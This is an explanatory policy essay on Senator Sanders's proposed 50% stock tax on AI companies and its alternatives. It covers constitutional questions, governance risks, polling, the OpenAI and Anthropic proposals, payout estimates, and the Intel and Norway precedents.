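The tax applies to any company with more than $200 million a year in gross receipts from AI. Gross receipts are roughly sales before costs, so a developer that loses billions of dollars would still qualify. The bill adds together the receipts of companies under common ownership, which makes it harder for a company to avoid the tax by splitting up. AI activities under the bill are running AI data centres, making chips and other computing equipment for AI, building advanced robots, and developing or selling models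 trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations.

That covers far more than chatbots. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* concludes that the government would end up with half of companies such as Amazon, Nvidia and Microsoft. Strictly, it would get half of their AI businesses, because the bill gives companies 90 days to separate those from the rest of their operations. Axios doubts that anyone could make that separation inside a large technology company. It also notes that many of the shareholders who would lose half their holdings are pension funds and retirement savers, the ordinary Americans Sanders wants to help.

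A fund in the Treasury would hold the shares, and a new body, the Independent Commission for Democratic AI, would vote them. The president would appoint its seven members, with the Senate's consent, from lists that two leaders of Congress supply. The Senate majority leader would supply the lists for the chair, a labour representative, an expert on AI, and a representative of public safety or national security. The Speaker of the House would supply those for the vice-chair, an experienced fund manager and a privacy expert. No more than four members could belong to one party. Members would serve five-year terms, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

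The commission would put as many representatives on each company's board as its shares allowed, which Sanders expects to be half the seats. Half the votes are enough to block a proposal but not to pass one. To pass one, the commission would need only one more vote from the other half, which would belong to founders, investment funds and employees who often disagree. In practice, this is a controlling stake or very close to one. The law professors, by contrast, wrote that they did "not envision a controlling interest" and left the tax rate to be decided politically.

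The bill also covers companies whose founders hold special voting shares. The payment must match the existing stock class by class, so a company with ten-vote shares would have to issue new ten-vote shares to the fund, which the fund would not get by buying ordinary stock. It is unclear how the rule would work at Anthropic, because the founders' single share carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters and two shares could not each carry that much.

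Directors normally have to act in the interests of the company and its shareholders. The public's directors would instead pursue five goals: worker welfare, public safety, fair competition among AI companies, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. Nobody could sue them for pursuing these goals, even if this harmed the company. The International Center for Law & Economics doubts that a federal commission can find one coherent public interest in AI, since people want conflicting things from it. There is some support for that doubt, because the five goals could easily conflict and the bill doesn't rank them.

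None of the five covers accuracy, free expression or political neutrality, and no clause forbids the commission from using its votes to change a model's outputs. The U.S. Senate bill requires the commission to publish its shareholder votes every quarter, but directors exert much of their influence in conversations that a voting record would not show. This is a serious gap, given how strongly supporters object to a few people shaping public discussion, but Congress could fill it with a short amendment.

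Congress could spend the fund's returns on direct payments to Americans, health care, education, housing and environmental protection. Each year, it could spend 5% of the fund's average value, less running costs. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office said in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that a first payment could exceed $1,000 a person. The bill forbids using the fund to rescue failing AI companies.

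These payments could work against another of Sanders's aims, which is to make sure Americans can slow AI down. In March he proposed a moratorium on new data centres, but the Free Beacon observes that half of the industry is worth a lot more without one. Once households came to expect a yearly payment, a commission that voted to delay a profitable model would reduce that payment.

### A tax or a taking

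The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without "just compensation", but Congress can levy taxes without compensating the people who pay them. The bill offers shareholders nothing in return for the new stock, so whether it survived a court challenge would probably depend on whether judges accepted that it is a tax.

Somin, responding to Sanders's article, says it plainly is not. The Supreme Court once found a taking when a New York landlord had to give up a small part of a roof for a cable box, so Sanders's plan could still be a taking even though it would leave owners the other half. Somin argues that if the word "tax" were enough, the government could take over a family's house by calling it a tax payable in land-use rights. He also thinks the demand for control counts against the bill, because deciding how to use a thing is a central part of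 owning it.

Bearer-Friend and Polcz anticipated this lawsuit. They reply that American governments have long collected some taxes in property instead of money, and that in 1929 the Supreme Court upheld a Maryland tax that businesses paid in oyster shells. They also rely on a distinction between fungible assets, which are interchangeable like dollars, and specific ones. On one reading of the case law, a demand for fungible assets is a tax, while a demand for a particular asset is a taking. Investors often treat publicly traded shares as equivalent to cash, but the professors acknowledge that no court has tested whether such shares are fungible in this sense.

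They also argue that issuing new shares confiscates nothing, because existing shareholders keep all their shares and only the value of each one falls. Suppose a company is worth $1 million and has 1,000 shares, of which an investor holds 50, worth $50,000. To give the Treasury half, the company has to issue another 1,000. The investor's 50 shares are then 2.5% of the company and worth $25,000. The investor would have lost the same amount if the government had taken 25 of the original shares, although a court might treat the two differently.

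The tax defence looks stronger for a small levy on listed companies than for this bill. Owning an oyster business's shells did not let Maryland run the business, whereas owning half of a company's voting stock would give the government power over the company. The bill also sets the debt as a number of shares rather than a sum of money, and the professors themselves say the largest constitutional question is whether a tax assessment must be in cash. OpenAI and Anthropic were not yet publicly traded when Sanders introduced the bill, which made their stock harder to treat like money. Opponents could also argue that the bill imposes a "direct tax", which the Constitution requires Congress to divide among the states by population. No court has ruled on a tax like this, so it is uncertain which side would win.

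In *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?*, Reuven Avi-Yonah, a tax scholar at the University of Michigan, offers a reason to find a tax paid in stock less strange, though he doesn't discuss the Takings Clause. He recounts the economist Dean Baker's view that the corporate tax already makes the government a kind of partner, since the government collects 21% of a company's profits and the company can use its losses to reduce later tax bills. Stock would then be another form of a claim the public already has. The comparison works for the money but not for control, because the corporate tax gives the Treasury no vote.

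Avi-Yonah is more interested in control. He doubts the fund would raise much, because AI companies typically pay no dividends, and he thinks the main benefit of the professors' plan is the power to regulate from inside. He would give the government a golden share in each leading AI firm, or treat the firms as public utilities, like the railways and power companies whose prices officials once set. He also raises a risk that Sanders doesn't mention, which is that voters might blame the government, as part-owner, for failing to prevent serious harm by an AI system.

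Somin suggests that Sanders could get around the Takings Clause as Trump has done, by using subsidies or regulatory pressure to make companies hand over shares. He thinks this approach is also legally doubtful, though less obviously so. The professors who inspired the bill think this route would be worse than no stake at all, even if it might survive in court more easily. They call voluntary deals a form of corruption, in which AI companies would in effect bribe the president to hold off regulation, and they expect the government would get shares without votes. In *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs*, Polcz and Bearer-Friend (2026) reject OpenAI's reported offer of 5% as a mistake.

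### The same votes under another president

Wilkins and Tucker give an example of what a public director could do. If managers were pushing programmers to turn out "exploitative and misleading AI slop" for quick profit, the board could make them withdraw the order or be dismissed. Many people would welcome that, but government appointees would then be deciding what counts as misleading and changing what an AI product shows its users, which is the power David Sacks warned about. Supporters and critics broadly agree on what a controlling stake could do, but disagree about who would be using it.

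Wilkins and Tucker admit that the present government might use a controlling stake badly. A "MAGA government" might push boards to enrich the president's family, and a centrist one might never challenge management. They want Congress to supervise the government's shareholder votes as it supervises regulation, and to reform campaign finance. Some of their allies would rather wait for a better administration, but Wilkins and Tucker think the country can't wait.

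They find encouragement in the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a federal lending agency created late in Herbert Hoover's presidency to provide Depression relief. Franklin Roosevelt expanded it to build housing, infrastructure and energy projects. This history shows that a later government can improve on a weak start, but also that a new president can use an inherited financial power for different ends, which is what Somin fears.

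Their foreign examples involve less control. Norway's sovereign wealth fund votes its shares to limit executives' pay and to put employees on boards, and the Norwegian government has told it to press companies towards net-zero emissions. But the fund spreads its money over more than 7,000 companies, and an investor of that kind mostly has to persuade companies to change. The American commission, by contrast, would hold half the votes in every large developer in the country.

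The limits on party membership and removal are the bill's main protection against a change of government. They are weaker than Bearer-Friend and Polcz suggest when they compare the commission to the Federal Reserve, which sets American interest rates with some independence from the White House. One party can hold four of the seven seats, and when it controls the White House and both houses of Congress, its leaders would write the lists and its president would choose from them. The bill also doesn't stagger the first members' terms. If all seven took office together, their terms would end together five years later, and whoever was president then could appoint a whole new commission.

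The commission would sit on the boards of rival companies, and competition between them is one of the main checks on any single developer that slants its answers. The bill forbids the commission to use its votes to coordinate how rivals compete. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* asks how anyone could enforce that rule when every public director has the same goals. Fixing prices would clearly break the rule, but a shared policy on how chatbots should discuss an election might not, because it is not obviously a matter of competition.

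### What Americans say they want

The bill's basic idea is popular. In its *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), the polling firm Verasight asked 1,690 American adults on June 18 and 19 whether they supported or opposed legislation that would make AI companies "transfer 50% of their stock to a fund owned by the American public". A random half read that Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed it, and the other half read only that "a Senator" had. The plan had 64% support with Sanders's name attached and 69% without it.

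Most of this support was mild. Without Sanders's name, 21% strongly supported the plan and 48% somewhat supported it. The survey listed no "don't know" answer, which people with no firm view might have chosen. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) reports that 82% of Democrats and 59% of Republicans were in favour without Sanders's name, and that Republican support fell to 48% when his name was included.

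Neither version of the question mentioned government votes, board seats or a commission that the president appoints. "A fund owned by the American public" could also describe shares that pay a dividend and carry no votes. The same survey found that 81% of respondents would let the federal government block the release of an AI system that it found to pose a risk, so Americans are not against official power over AI companies, but the government can block a dangerous product without owning the company that made it.

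## The case for sharing the gains without a say in the companies

A public fund could own shares in AI companies and pay the returns to Americans without having a vote on what the companies do. Supporters of this arrangement would leave control of the companies where it is, and the government would still regulate AI through laws rather than as a shareholder. Sam Altman described this division of work in a Financial Times article that Axios quotes, with AI companies building the technology and "citizens and their elected representatives" deciding the rules for it.

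OpenAI, Anthropic and the White House have all talked about giving Americans part of the gains, but none has published terms that settle who would vote the shares.

### OpenAI's fund and Altman's 5%

OpenAI described its Public Wealth Fund in "Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age", a paper on how governments should prepare for superintelligence, which the company defines as AI that can outperform the smartest humans even when those humans have AI to help them. OpenAI warned that the gains might end up with a few "firms like OpenAI", according to The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay*.

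One remedy in OpenAI's paper is a fund that would give every citizen a stake in the growth that AI brings, including people who have no investments now. Gardels quotes the proposal in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*. The fund could buy "diversified, long-term assets", both in AI companies and in the many other firms that use AI, and pay the returns directly to citizens. OpenAI says policymakers and AI companies should work out together where the first money would come from. In *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), the web page accompanying the paper, OpenAI calls its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory".

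Gardels cites a more specific proposal that Altman made elsewhere, to tax companies above a certain size at 2.5% of their market value each year, payable in shares. If a company issued new shares to pay the tax and the fund never sold any, the fund would own about 5% of the company after two years, 22% after ten and half after about 27. Altman's tax would eventually reach the fraction that Sanders wants at once, and if the shares carried ordinary votes, the fund would also gain control.

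The 5% offer that became public in July is much smaller. Tom's Hardware reports that Altman had raised it with Trump, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. *'Make AI work for ordinary people'* (Munis, 2026) reports that Altman had also asked to see Sanders, and that the two met for nearly an hour in June. Altman told the senator he agreed the public should have equity in AI companies but couldn't support 50%.

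The offer also differs from the April plan in what the public would own. A stake in OpenAI pays off only if OpenAI does well. The Public Wealth Fund would hold a wider range of investments, so it would also gain if a rival overtook OpenAI or if most of the profit from AI went to the businesses that use it. Altman wants every leading American developer to contribute the same 5%, which would address the first risk but not the second.

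Would 5% bring any control? Probably very little, even if the shares carried votes, because OpenAI's nonprofit appoints the company's directors.

### Shares in children's accounts

Trump has talked about a public stake mostly as a way to make people richer. In June, Fortune (2026) quoted him as saying that the companies would be "giving back something to the public" and that the public would become very rich. The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake* quotes him as saying that the public could "essentially become a partner". A business partner normally has a say in running the business, but Trump hasn't explained whether he meant the word that way. Vice President JD Vance said that Trump prefers equity to cash payouts.

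The day after Trump's first remarks, Stan (2026) noted in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* that no legal mechanism existed for giving Americans such shares. Munis, citing Semafor, reports that Trump's officials also favoured different mechanisms, with Lutnick supporting a sovereign wealth fund and Bessent wanting to put the equity into Trump Accounts.

Congress created Trump Accounts, which are investment accounts for children, in 2025. The government puts $1,000 into an account for each American child born from 2025 to 2028, and families, employers and charities can add more. Bessent has called them "the greatest merger in history between Wall Street and Main Street" (Fortune, February 2026).

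Officials couldn't put OpenAI shares directly into these accounts. The law lets the accounts hold only broad index funds, which buy shares in all the companies on a list such as the S&P 500, as The White House's *Landmark Dell Gift Supercharges Trump Accounts for America’s Kids* (2025) explains. Congress would have to change that rule, or someone would have to sell the AI shares and deposit the cash. The second option may not require Congress to act. A qualifying charity can already contribute to the account of every child in the country, so a charity that owned AI shares could sell some and give the proceeds to children. The children would then own part of the whole stock market rather than part of one developer, which is probably safer for them.

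This route gives neither officials nor the children a vote, because the managers of an index fund normally vote its shares.

Anthropic wants to widen what the children's accounts can hold. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* objects that they can hold only index funds, "not a stake in AI companies", but the big index funds already own Nvidia, Microsoft, Google's parent Alphabet and Meta. They didn't own Anthropic or OpenAI, which were still private when Anthropic wrote this. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that OpenAI now expects to do so next year. Once the indexes add the two companies, the accounts will hold a little of both without any new law.

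The fullest plan from a developer other than OpenAI is the economic policy framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June. It matches policies to the level of unemployment:

- **About 5% unemployment:** Congress would make the children's accounts permanent and extend them, first to young adults entering work and to workers in jobs that AI threatens, and eventually to all working-age adults. Equity in AI companies could provide some of the money. Holders could withdraw it to retrain or move house.
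- **About 10%:** The priority would be longer and more reliable unemployment insurance, with payments for people who had used theirs up.
- **Above any historical peak:** Wealth funds that own stakes in AI appear here, in a list of candidates that also includes basic income and part-ownership for workers. Anthropic says it isn't ready to advocate any of them.

Anthropic would give individuals shares early and study a state fund for use in an emergency, whereas OpenAI proposed creating a fund straight away. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested a universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, if AI permanently reduces the demand for workers. He would pay for it by taxing "relevant companies" or raising the tax on capital gains. Elon Musk, who owns much of xAI's parent company, has also endorsed basic income.

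### Wages, profits and who owns the shares

These plans share an economic argument, which goes like this:

1. A country's income goes partly to workers, as wages, and partly to the owners of capital, as profits, interest and rent. Capital here means companies, machines, buildings and land.
2. When AI does a job that a person used to do, the employer stops paying a wage and pays a smaller sum to an AI supplier. Unless competition passes the saving on to customers, it goes to owners.
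3. If this happens in enough jobs at once, owners receive a larger part of the country's income. Wages can fall even while the economy grows.
4. Few people own much capital. The richest 10% of Americans hold 93% of equities, by the figure Gardels gives.
5. People who live on wages therefore lose, unless they are given shares or the government taxes the owners and passes the money on.

Suppose a country has an income of 100, of which workers get 60 and owners 40. AI then doubles the country's income to 200, but wages drop to 50. Owners now receive 150, nearly four times as much as before, while workers who own no capital are a sixth poorer. A public fund that owned a fifteenth of all the capital would receive 10, enough to make up the workers' loss. If it owned a fifth, it would receive 30, and distributing that to workers would leave them a third better off than before.

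The fund in this example owns part of every business, including shops, factories and farms as well as AI companies. A fund that held only AI developers would need a much larger stake in them to have the same effect, unless the developers kept most of the gains. Competition might well prevent that by forcing them to sell AI cheaply. The gains would then go to the companies that use AI, as profit, or to their customers, as lower prices. This is a good reason to prefer OpenAI's diversified fund to a block of OpenAI shares.

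How far wages will fall is uncertain. The economic models Anthropic cites range from modest productivity growth to a case in which output doubles and wages collapse. Anthropic also cites early American evidence that employment has grown more slowly for entry-level workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. That is consistent with the second step, but it does not show a fall in wages across the economy. Trammell and Ho (2026) point out in *Controlling the capital after AGI* that inequality could increase greatly even if many well-paid jobs survive, because capital's share of income could still rise.

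The government could respond by taxing owners more and sending everyone a cheque. One difficulty is that governments now collect much of their money from wages. Drawing on a 2025 paper by the economists Korinek and Lockwood on public finance under transformative AI, Anthropic notes that effective tax rates are substantially higher on labour than on capital. As income shifts from labour to capital, tax revenue shrinks as a share of the economy.

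Suppose the country in the example taxes wages at 25% and capital income at 15%. Before AI, the government collects 15 from workers and 6 from owners, or 21% of the country's income. After AI, it collects 12.5 and 22.5, or 17.5%. Revenue has risen from 21 to 35, but it is a smaller share of the country's income just as more people need support. A public shareholding avoids this problem because its returns rise with profits, although a higher tax rate on capital would also solve it.

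Trammell and Ho, who work at the research group Epoch AI, ask why a government should hand out capital when it could hand out cash and let people buy shares if they want them. They give three possible reasons:

- People might save too little of the cash, or invest it badly.
- Wide ownership might protect everyone, because a few people who owned most of the capital could use it to gain political power.
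- Large investors can do things that small ones can't, such as buying into private companies.

The third reason was strong while OpenAI and Anthropic were both private, but it is weaker now that anyone with a brokerage account can buy Anthropic shares.

They also describe a worry about relying on a basic income. Workers have political power partly because the economy needs them and they can strike. If AI took that power away, people who depended on a basic income might be unable to defend their payments, whereas owners of capital would still have something the economy needed. Trammell and Ho aren't sure the worry is justified, since every rich country has kept up large payments to the elderly and disabled, whose labour isn't considered very valuable.

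Much of the protection that capital offers over a cheque comes from control, which is a problem for anyone who wants the public to have only cash rights. Owners of non-voting shares can't stop the company from doing anything, though they do have a legal claim to dividends, which a later Congress would find harder to cancel than a benefit. But if a state fund owns the shares and Congress decides each year what to do with the returns, citizens depend on politicians much as they would with basic income. *Universal Basic Capital*, by Berggruen and Gardels, argues for giving everyone an ownership stake. A personal account serves that purpose better than a fund because the shares belong to the person.

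### What the shares would pay

In March, 5% of OpenAI was worth $42.6 billion, enough for a one-time payment of $125 to each of about 340 million US residents. If a fund kept the shares and paid out 5% of their value every year, each person would get about $6 a year.

OpenAI is worth more now. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, describes a November funding round at $1.25 trillion, which makes the 5% stake worth $62.5 billion. That is $184 per person, or about $9 a year.

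Sanders has promised much more, because his bill would take ten times the share from many more companies. Paying every resident $1,000 a year would cost about $340 billion, a little under 5% of the $7 trillion his office expects the fund to hold. If the same companies gave 5% of their stock instead of 50%, the fund would hold $700 billion and could pay each person $103 a year. Altman's plan would raise less than that, because it covers only the leading AI developers.

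The table gives the yearly payment per resident at a 5% payout, and how it would change if valuations halved or rose tenfold.

| Public stake | Valuations halve | As valued | Valuations rise tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI, March valuation | $3 | $6 | $63 |
| 5% of OpenAI, November valuation | $5 | $9 | $92 |
| 5% of all companies in Sanders's plan | $51 | $103 | $1,030 |
| 50% of all companies in Sanders's plan | $515 | $1,030 | $10,300 |

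A 5% stake in the whole group would pay what Sanders promises only after the companies' combined value rose tenfold to $140 trillion, more than four times what the American economy produces in a year. Even then, the payment would be less than a typical full-time worker earns in a week.

Valuations can also fall short of expectations. In September, OpenAI hoped to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. EconoTimes reports that the company cut its targets to $20 billion and $1.25 trillion because investors showed less interest than it expected.

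All of these payments depend on the fund being able to turn 5% of its value into cash each year. A company pays the same dividend on every share of a given class, so the companies would have to pay out about $680 billion in total for Sanders's fund to receive $340 billion on its half. OpenAI and Anthropic were not profitable when Sanders introduced the bill. When reporters asked what would happen if they stayed unprofitable, Sanders said, "We will see what happens," and added that Americans couldn't lose money because they weren't buying the stock.

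The fund could sell shares instead. If it sold 5% of its holding every year, half of its shares would be gone in less than 14 years. It could still keep up its payments indefinitely if the remaining shares grew in value by at least 5% a year. If share prices didn't change, the payments would shrink along with the holding.

### Small sums and political favours

The blog post *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success* calls the offer a bad bargain. It argues that dividends from 5% of the sector won't replace wages and would depend on valuations continuing to rise. The dividends would also tie the welfare of people who had lost their jobs to the success of the companies responsible.

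Paying only the people who need it doesn't help much. At 10% unemployment, about 17 million Americans would be out of work, and a 5% payout from the March stake would give each of them $125 a year.

Supporters can reply that a stake is worth more the earlier people get it. About 14 million children will have been born in the four years that qualify for the government's $1,000. If they alone received OpenAI's 5%, each would get about $3,000, which would grow to roughly $10,000 by age 18 at 7% a year. That is a meaningful sum, but their parents, who could lose their jobs, would get nothing. Anthropic concedes that accounts that grow slowly can't by themselves make up for permanent job losses that happen soon.

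A stake might still work as insurance. If AI took over a large part of the country's work, AI companies would probably be worth far more than today, so the payments would be largest when people needed them most. If AI fell short of expectations, the payments would be tiny, but most people would still have their wages. This insurance would fail if AI replaced workers while competition kept developers' profits low, which is another argument for a fund with wider holdings.

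OpenAI's April paper proposed both a wealth fund and an expansion of tested programmes such as unemployment insurance, so Futurism is wrong to complain that it offered the fund instead of the expansion. The Decoder's summary lists more flexible unemployment benefits, rapid cash assistance and training vouchers, along with higher taxes on capital gains for top earners. Critics can fairly say that Altman took the fund to the president and that there is no report of him pressing as hard for the taxes.

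Some observers suspect the motives behind these proposals. *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes the April paper as a kind of advertisement from a company under pressure ahead of its stock-market listing. The Decoder observed that a close tie to the government just before the listing would also give the company political protection against regulation. One investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the 5% offer looked like a "political move" to win favour with the administration. News of the offer came out less than a week after OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

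Such a gift could easily pay for itself. If OpenAI gave away 5% of its shares, its other owners would keep 95% of the company. They would come out ahead if the government's goodwill made the whole company at least 5.3% more valuable, perhaps because it could release new models sooner.

Altman's defenders can point out that he first raised the idea in early 2025, long before the government held back any OpenAI model and long before the company's listing, which has slipped to 2027. He may still have wanted favour, since a company has reasons to seek a new administration's goodwill at any time. A better defence is that recipients get the same money whatever the donor's motive. But if officials went easier on OpenAI in return, the public would get weaker oversight along with its dividend.

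Altman's condition that every leading developer give the same share matters because OpenAI might gain an advantage over Google or Anthropic if it gave alone. If Congress required the same 5% from all of them, no company could use its contribution to get ahead of its rivals, and officials would have nothing to negotiate. The industry as a whole might still hope for gentler treatment. Altman and the White House have been discussing a voluntary deal, which would have neither safeguard.

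Even a generous dividend wouldn't answer Sanders's complaint that a few people control the technology. OpenAI's April paper suggests other ways to give the public a voice. Developers would publish descriptions of how their models should behave, and governments would set up ways for a representative range of people to comment on those descriptions. The paper also calls for audits to find "hidden loyalties" in models, or concealed tendencies to serve some person or group. These measures address what chatbots tell people more directly than a shareholder vote would, and governments could adopt them without owning any shares.

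## The case for taxes and publicly built models instead of shares

Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, and Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, share Senator Bernie Sanders's worry about a few billionaires controlling AI, but they think public ownership would give AI companies more power. Sanders and Schneier (2026) argue in *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* that a government with shares in AI companies would start to want what other shareholders want. It would have reasons to remove regulations, tolerate the exploitation of workers and users, suppress competition and promote AI even where it isn't suitable.

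Sanders and Schneier use Nvidia as an example. If the company's value grew from $5 trillion to $10 trillion, a public fund's stake would double too, so they expect the fund's managers to back chip sales as eagerly as any private investor. David Sacks feared that ownership would give officials power over companies, but Sanders and Schneier mostly fear that companies would gain power over officials.

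One alternative to government shares is to pursue the senator's two aims separately, using taxes to share the wealth and a publicly built AI model to influence how the technology develops. This plan is better than shares only if owning them makes a government more protective of AI companies than it would otherwise be, and taxing the companies does not.

### How officials promoted Intel

The Intel deal is the best American test so far. In August 2025, while the administration was still considering a stake in the company, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that it would not be aimed at forcing American companies to buy Intel's chips, according to CTech, an Israeli technology news site. The day after the deal, Fortune (2025) reported critics' concerns that companies might feel pressed to buy the chips anyway, even if they were worse, to win favour with Trump.

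Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then looked for customers for Intel. The Express Tribune (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in May that he had met repeatedly over the previous year with Apple's Tim Cook, Elon Musk and Nvidia's Jensen Huang to seek their business. Patterson and Mallaby tell a similar story about telephone calls, citing the New York Times. Nvidia invested $5 billion in Intel in September 2025 and agreed to buy custom data-centre chips. In April 2026 Musk said that Tesla would use Intel's newest manufacturing process at a planned chip complex in Austin.

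Washington had leverage over Apple through tariffs. In the summer of 2025, Cook was lobbying the government to drop a planned 100% tariff on imported semiconductors, which would have raised Apple's production costs. Apple won an exemption by promising to invest hundreds of billions of dollars more in the United States. During those talks, Trump and Lutnick asked Cook to have Intel make some of Apple's chips, according to 中财网's *强力施压苹果、英伟达，为了扶持英特尔，白宫“手段尽出”* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal investigation that drew on government officials.

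In June 2026 Trump announced an Apple–Intel deal on social media, and Intel's shares rose 9%. The announcement surprised Intel's executives, among others, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in *Intel, Apple were in talks for months about chip deal* (Goswami, 2026). The government's Intel stake was worth tens of billions of dollars, so the post probably added a few billion to its value on paper.

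It is harder to show that ownership caused any of this. The government seems to have made its request to Apple before it owned any Intel shares, or at about the same time. Trump's stated reason was that the country needs to design and make its own chips, and Commerce officials wanted less production in Taiwan, South Korea and Japan. A government that owned no shares could want the same things. The customers also had commercial reasons, because chip factories were short of capacity. Jacob Feldgoise, an analyst at Georgetown University, told the Journal that Intel's technology was gaining credibility.

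The government's stake in Intel may have brought officials closer to the company, even though the deal describes the government as a passive shareholder. 中财网 reports that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, travels to Washington about once a month and regularly phones Lutnick about customers. Intel's finance chief briefs a senior Commerce official every quarter. After Nvidia's investment, Trump boasted about the stake by posting an AI-generated picture of himself looking at a chart of Intel's stock, which showed that the government's stake had gained 50% (CTech).

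Scott Lincicome, a trade lawyer at the Cato Institute, warns that being the government's favourite helps a company only while it does well, because politicians have short timelines. Intel's contract-manufacturing business had lost $10.4 billion over the previous four quarters, so the government may have to decide whether to keep favouring Intel.

The Apple episode is the most worrying part for AI developers. Apple wanted a tariff exemption from officials, who used the occasion to ask it to give business to a third company. A government that owned part of OpenAI could similarly use export controls or release reviews to get other companies to buy from OpenAI, or to slow its rivals down. Mallaby describes a government in that role as OpenAI's "chief salesperson".

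### Norway and the technology giants

Sanders and Schneier's main example is Norway. They argue that the Norwegian fund's stakes in oil companies haven't made those companies greener, and that dependence on them has held the government back from acting on climate change. But Norway's dependence on oil comes mainly from its 78% tax on oil companies' profits and its two-thirds stake in the producer Equinor, which it owns directly rather than through the fund. Much of the dependence therefore comes from a tax, which is the tool they recommend.

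Norway's technology shares are better evidence for their argument. An independent Council on Ethics used to advise the central bank, which manages the fund, on which companies to exclude for serious ethical violations. In August 2025 the fund sold its shares in the American company Caterpillar over the use of its bulldozers in the Palestinian territories, and the US State Department objected. The council was also investigating several technology companies, and a United Nations rapporteur had reported that Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet gave the Israeli government access to their cloud and AI technologies.

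On November 4, Norway's parliament suspended the exclusion rules by 85 votes to 17, according to Bloomberg's *Norway Lawmakers Back Raising the Bar for Oil Fund Divestments* (2025). The council could keep monitoring companies but could no longer recommend excluding them. The central bank would raise concerns with companies and vote its shares, and could still sell them within its ordinary mandate.

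The finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, openly gave financial reasons. He argued that a fund unable to own the world's largest companies could hardly remain a global index fund, according to the pensions magazine IPE. The seven biggest American technology companies made up more than 15% of the fund's shareholdings, and the fund pays for about a quarter of the national budget, according to the Irish Times. Stoltenberg feared that the Caterpillar sale would become a "template". Bloomberg's *Norway Averted $230 Billion Tech Sale With Oil Fund Ethics Pause* (2025) estimated that up to $230 billion of technology shares were at risk of being sold.

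The Norwegian Ministry of Finance gave other reasons in *The Government Follows Up on the Parliament's Decision Regarding the Ethical Framework* (2025), a press release that names no technology company. It cited the worst security situation since the Second World War, complicated supply chains and the blurring line between civilian and military technology. The ministry kept both of the fund's ethical objectives, which are to earn money for present and future generations and to avoid companies that contribute to serious violations.

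Cecilie Hellestveit, who resigned from the ethics council in protest, said the technology shares had never been at risk and that the decision "had no root in reality" (Bloomberg's *Norway Big Tech Holdings Weren't at Risk, Ex-Ethics Adviser Says* (2025)). Some leading Norwegian academics sided with the minister, arguing that large, arbitrary exclusions threatened the fund's successful strategy. Either way, the government changed an ethical rule because it feared losing the shares, and that fear matters more to Sanders and Schneier's argument than whether the council would have recommended a sale.

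The suspension was supposed to be temporary, but a government-appointed committee has proposed loosening the rules permanently. Its report of October 15, 2026 recommends that the central bank normally try to influence a company before excluding it. The council would still assess ethical risks but would no longer recommend what to do about them (NHH, *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics*, 2026). Financial considerations could sometimes outweigh ethical ones, according to Tveitdal's *Vil ikke skjerpe oljefondets klimakrav* (2026).

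Roger Schjerva, a director at a public affairs firm, thinks this would make the technology giants "too big to exclude". His *Belønner vi bølla i det Hvite hus?* (2026) notes that the central bank would have to consider whether an exclusion kept the fund broadly diversified and how strongly the company's home country might retaliate. Large companies from powerful countries would get more protection than small ones from weak countries. Norway hasn't adopted the proposals. Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre said the government would form its opinion after a public consultation (Norway's News in English, *Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm*, 2026).

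The rule Norway relaxed governed its own investments and did not bind Microsoft. Part of the pressure on Norway came from Washington, which an American fund wouldn't have to fear. But the financial temptation would be much greater in the United States, because Senator Sanders's fund would start with only AI-related shares, and the government that owned it would also write the rules for those companies.

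David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro's *When Governments Regulate Governments* (2016) more directly compares how regulators treat public and private organisations, using two American laws, the Clean Air Act and the Safe Drinking Water Act. Public bodies broke these laws more often than private firms did, and regulators were less likely to penalise them for it. This supports the worry about leniency, but a town's waterworks differs from a profitable company that the state partly owns, because taxpayers end up paying the waterworks' fines and a regulator can't easily shut it down.

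### A government that taxes also has an interest

Governments already have reasons to favour large companies that pay taxes and employ voters, so defenders of a public stake can reply that owning shares would add little to that bias. How much it would add depends on the size of the stake.

If a new safety rule costs an AI company $1 billion in profit, a government that owns no shares loses $210 million in tax, at the 21% federal rate. A government that also owns 5% of the company loses 5% of the remaining $790 million too, for a total of about $250 million. With a 50% stake, it loses $605 million, nearly three times the loss from tax alone. The reply therefore works reasonably well for Altman's 5% but poorly for the senator's 50%.

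Share prices also react sooner than tax receipts, because they drop as soon as investors expect profits to fall, while tax revenue drops when profits actually fall. If a proposed rule cut AI share prices by 10%, the senator's $7 trillion fund would lose $700 billion on paper before the rule took effect. Officials would find it hard to ignore a loss equal to about two years of $1,000 payments to every resident.

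The point about employers is weaker for AI than for carmakers or steelworks, because AI developers employ few people relative to their value. A public stake in OpenAI, unlike its payroll, could give households in every district a reason to care about the company's profits.

A tax can give the government some of the same financial interest in AI as shares would. If it taxed each use of AI and spent the money on popular programmes, it would gain from more use, including careless use. But governments sometimes restrict activities that bring in tax revenue. They tax cigarettes, for example, and have still banned smoking in restaurants.

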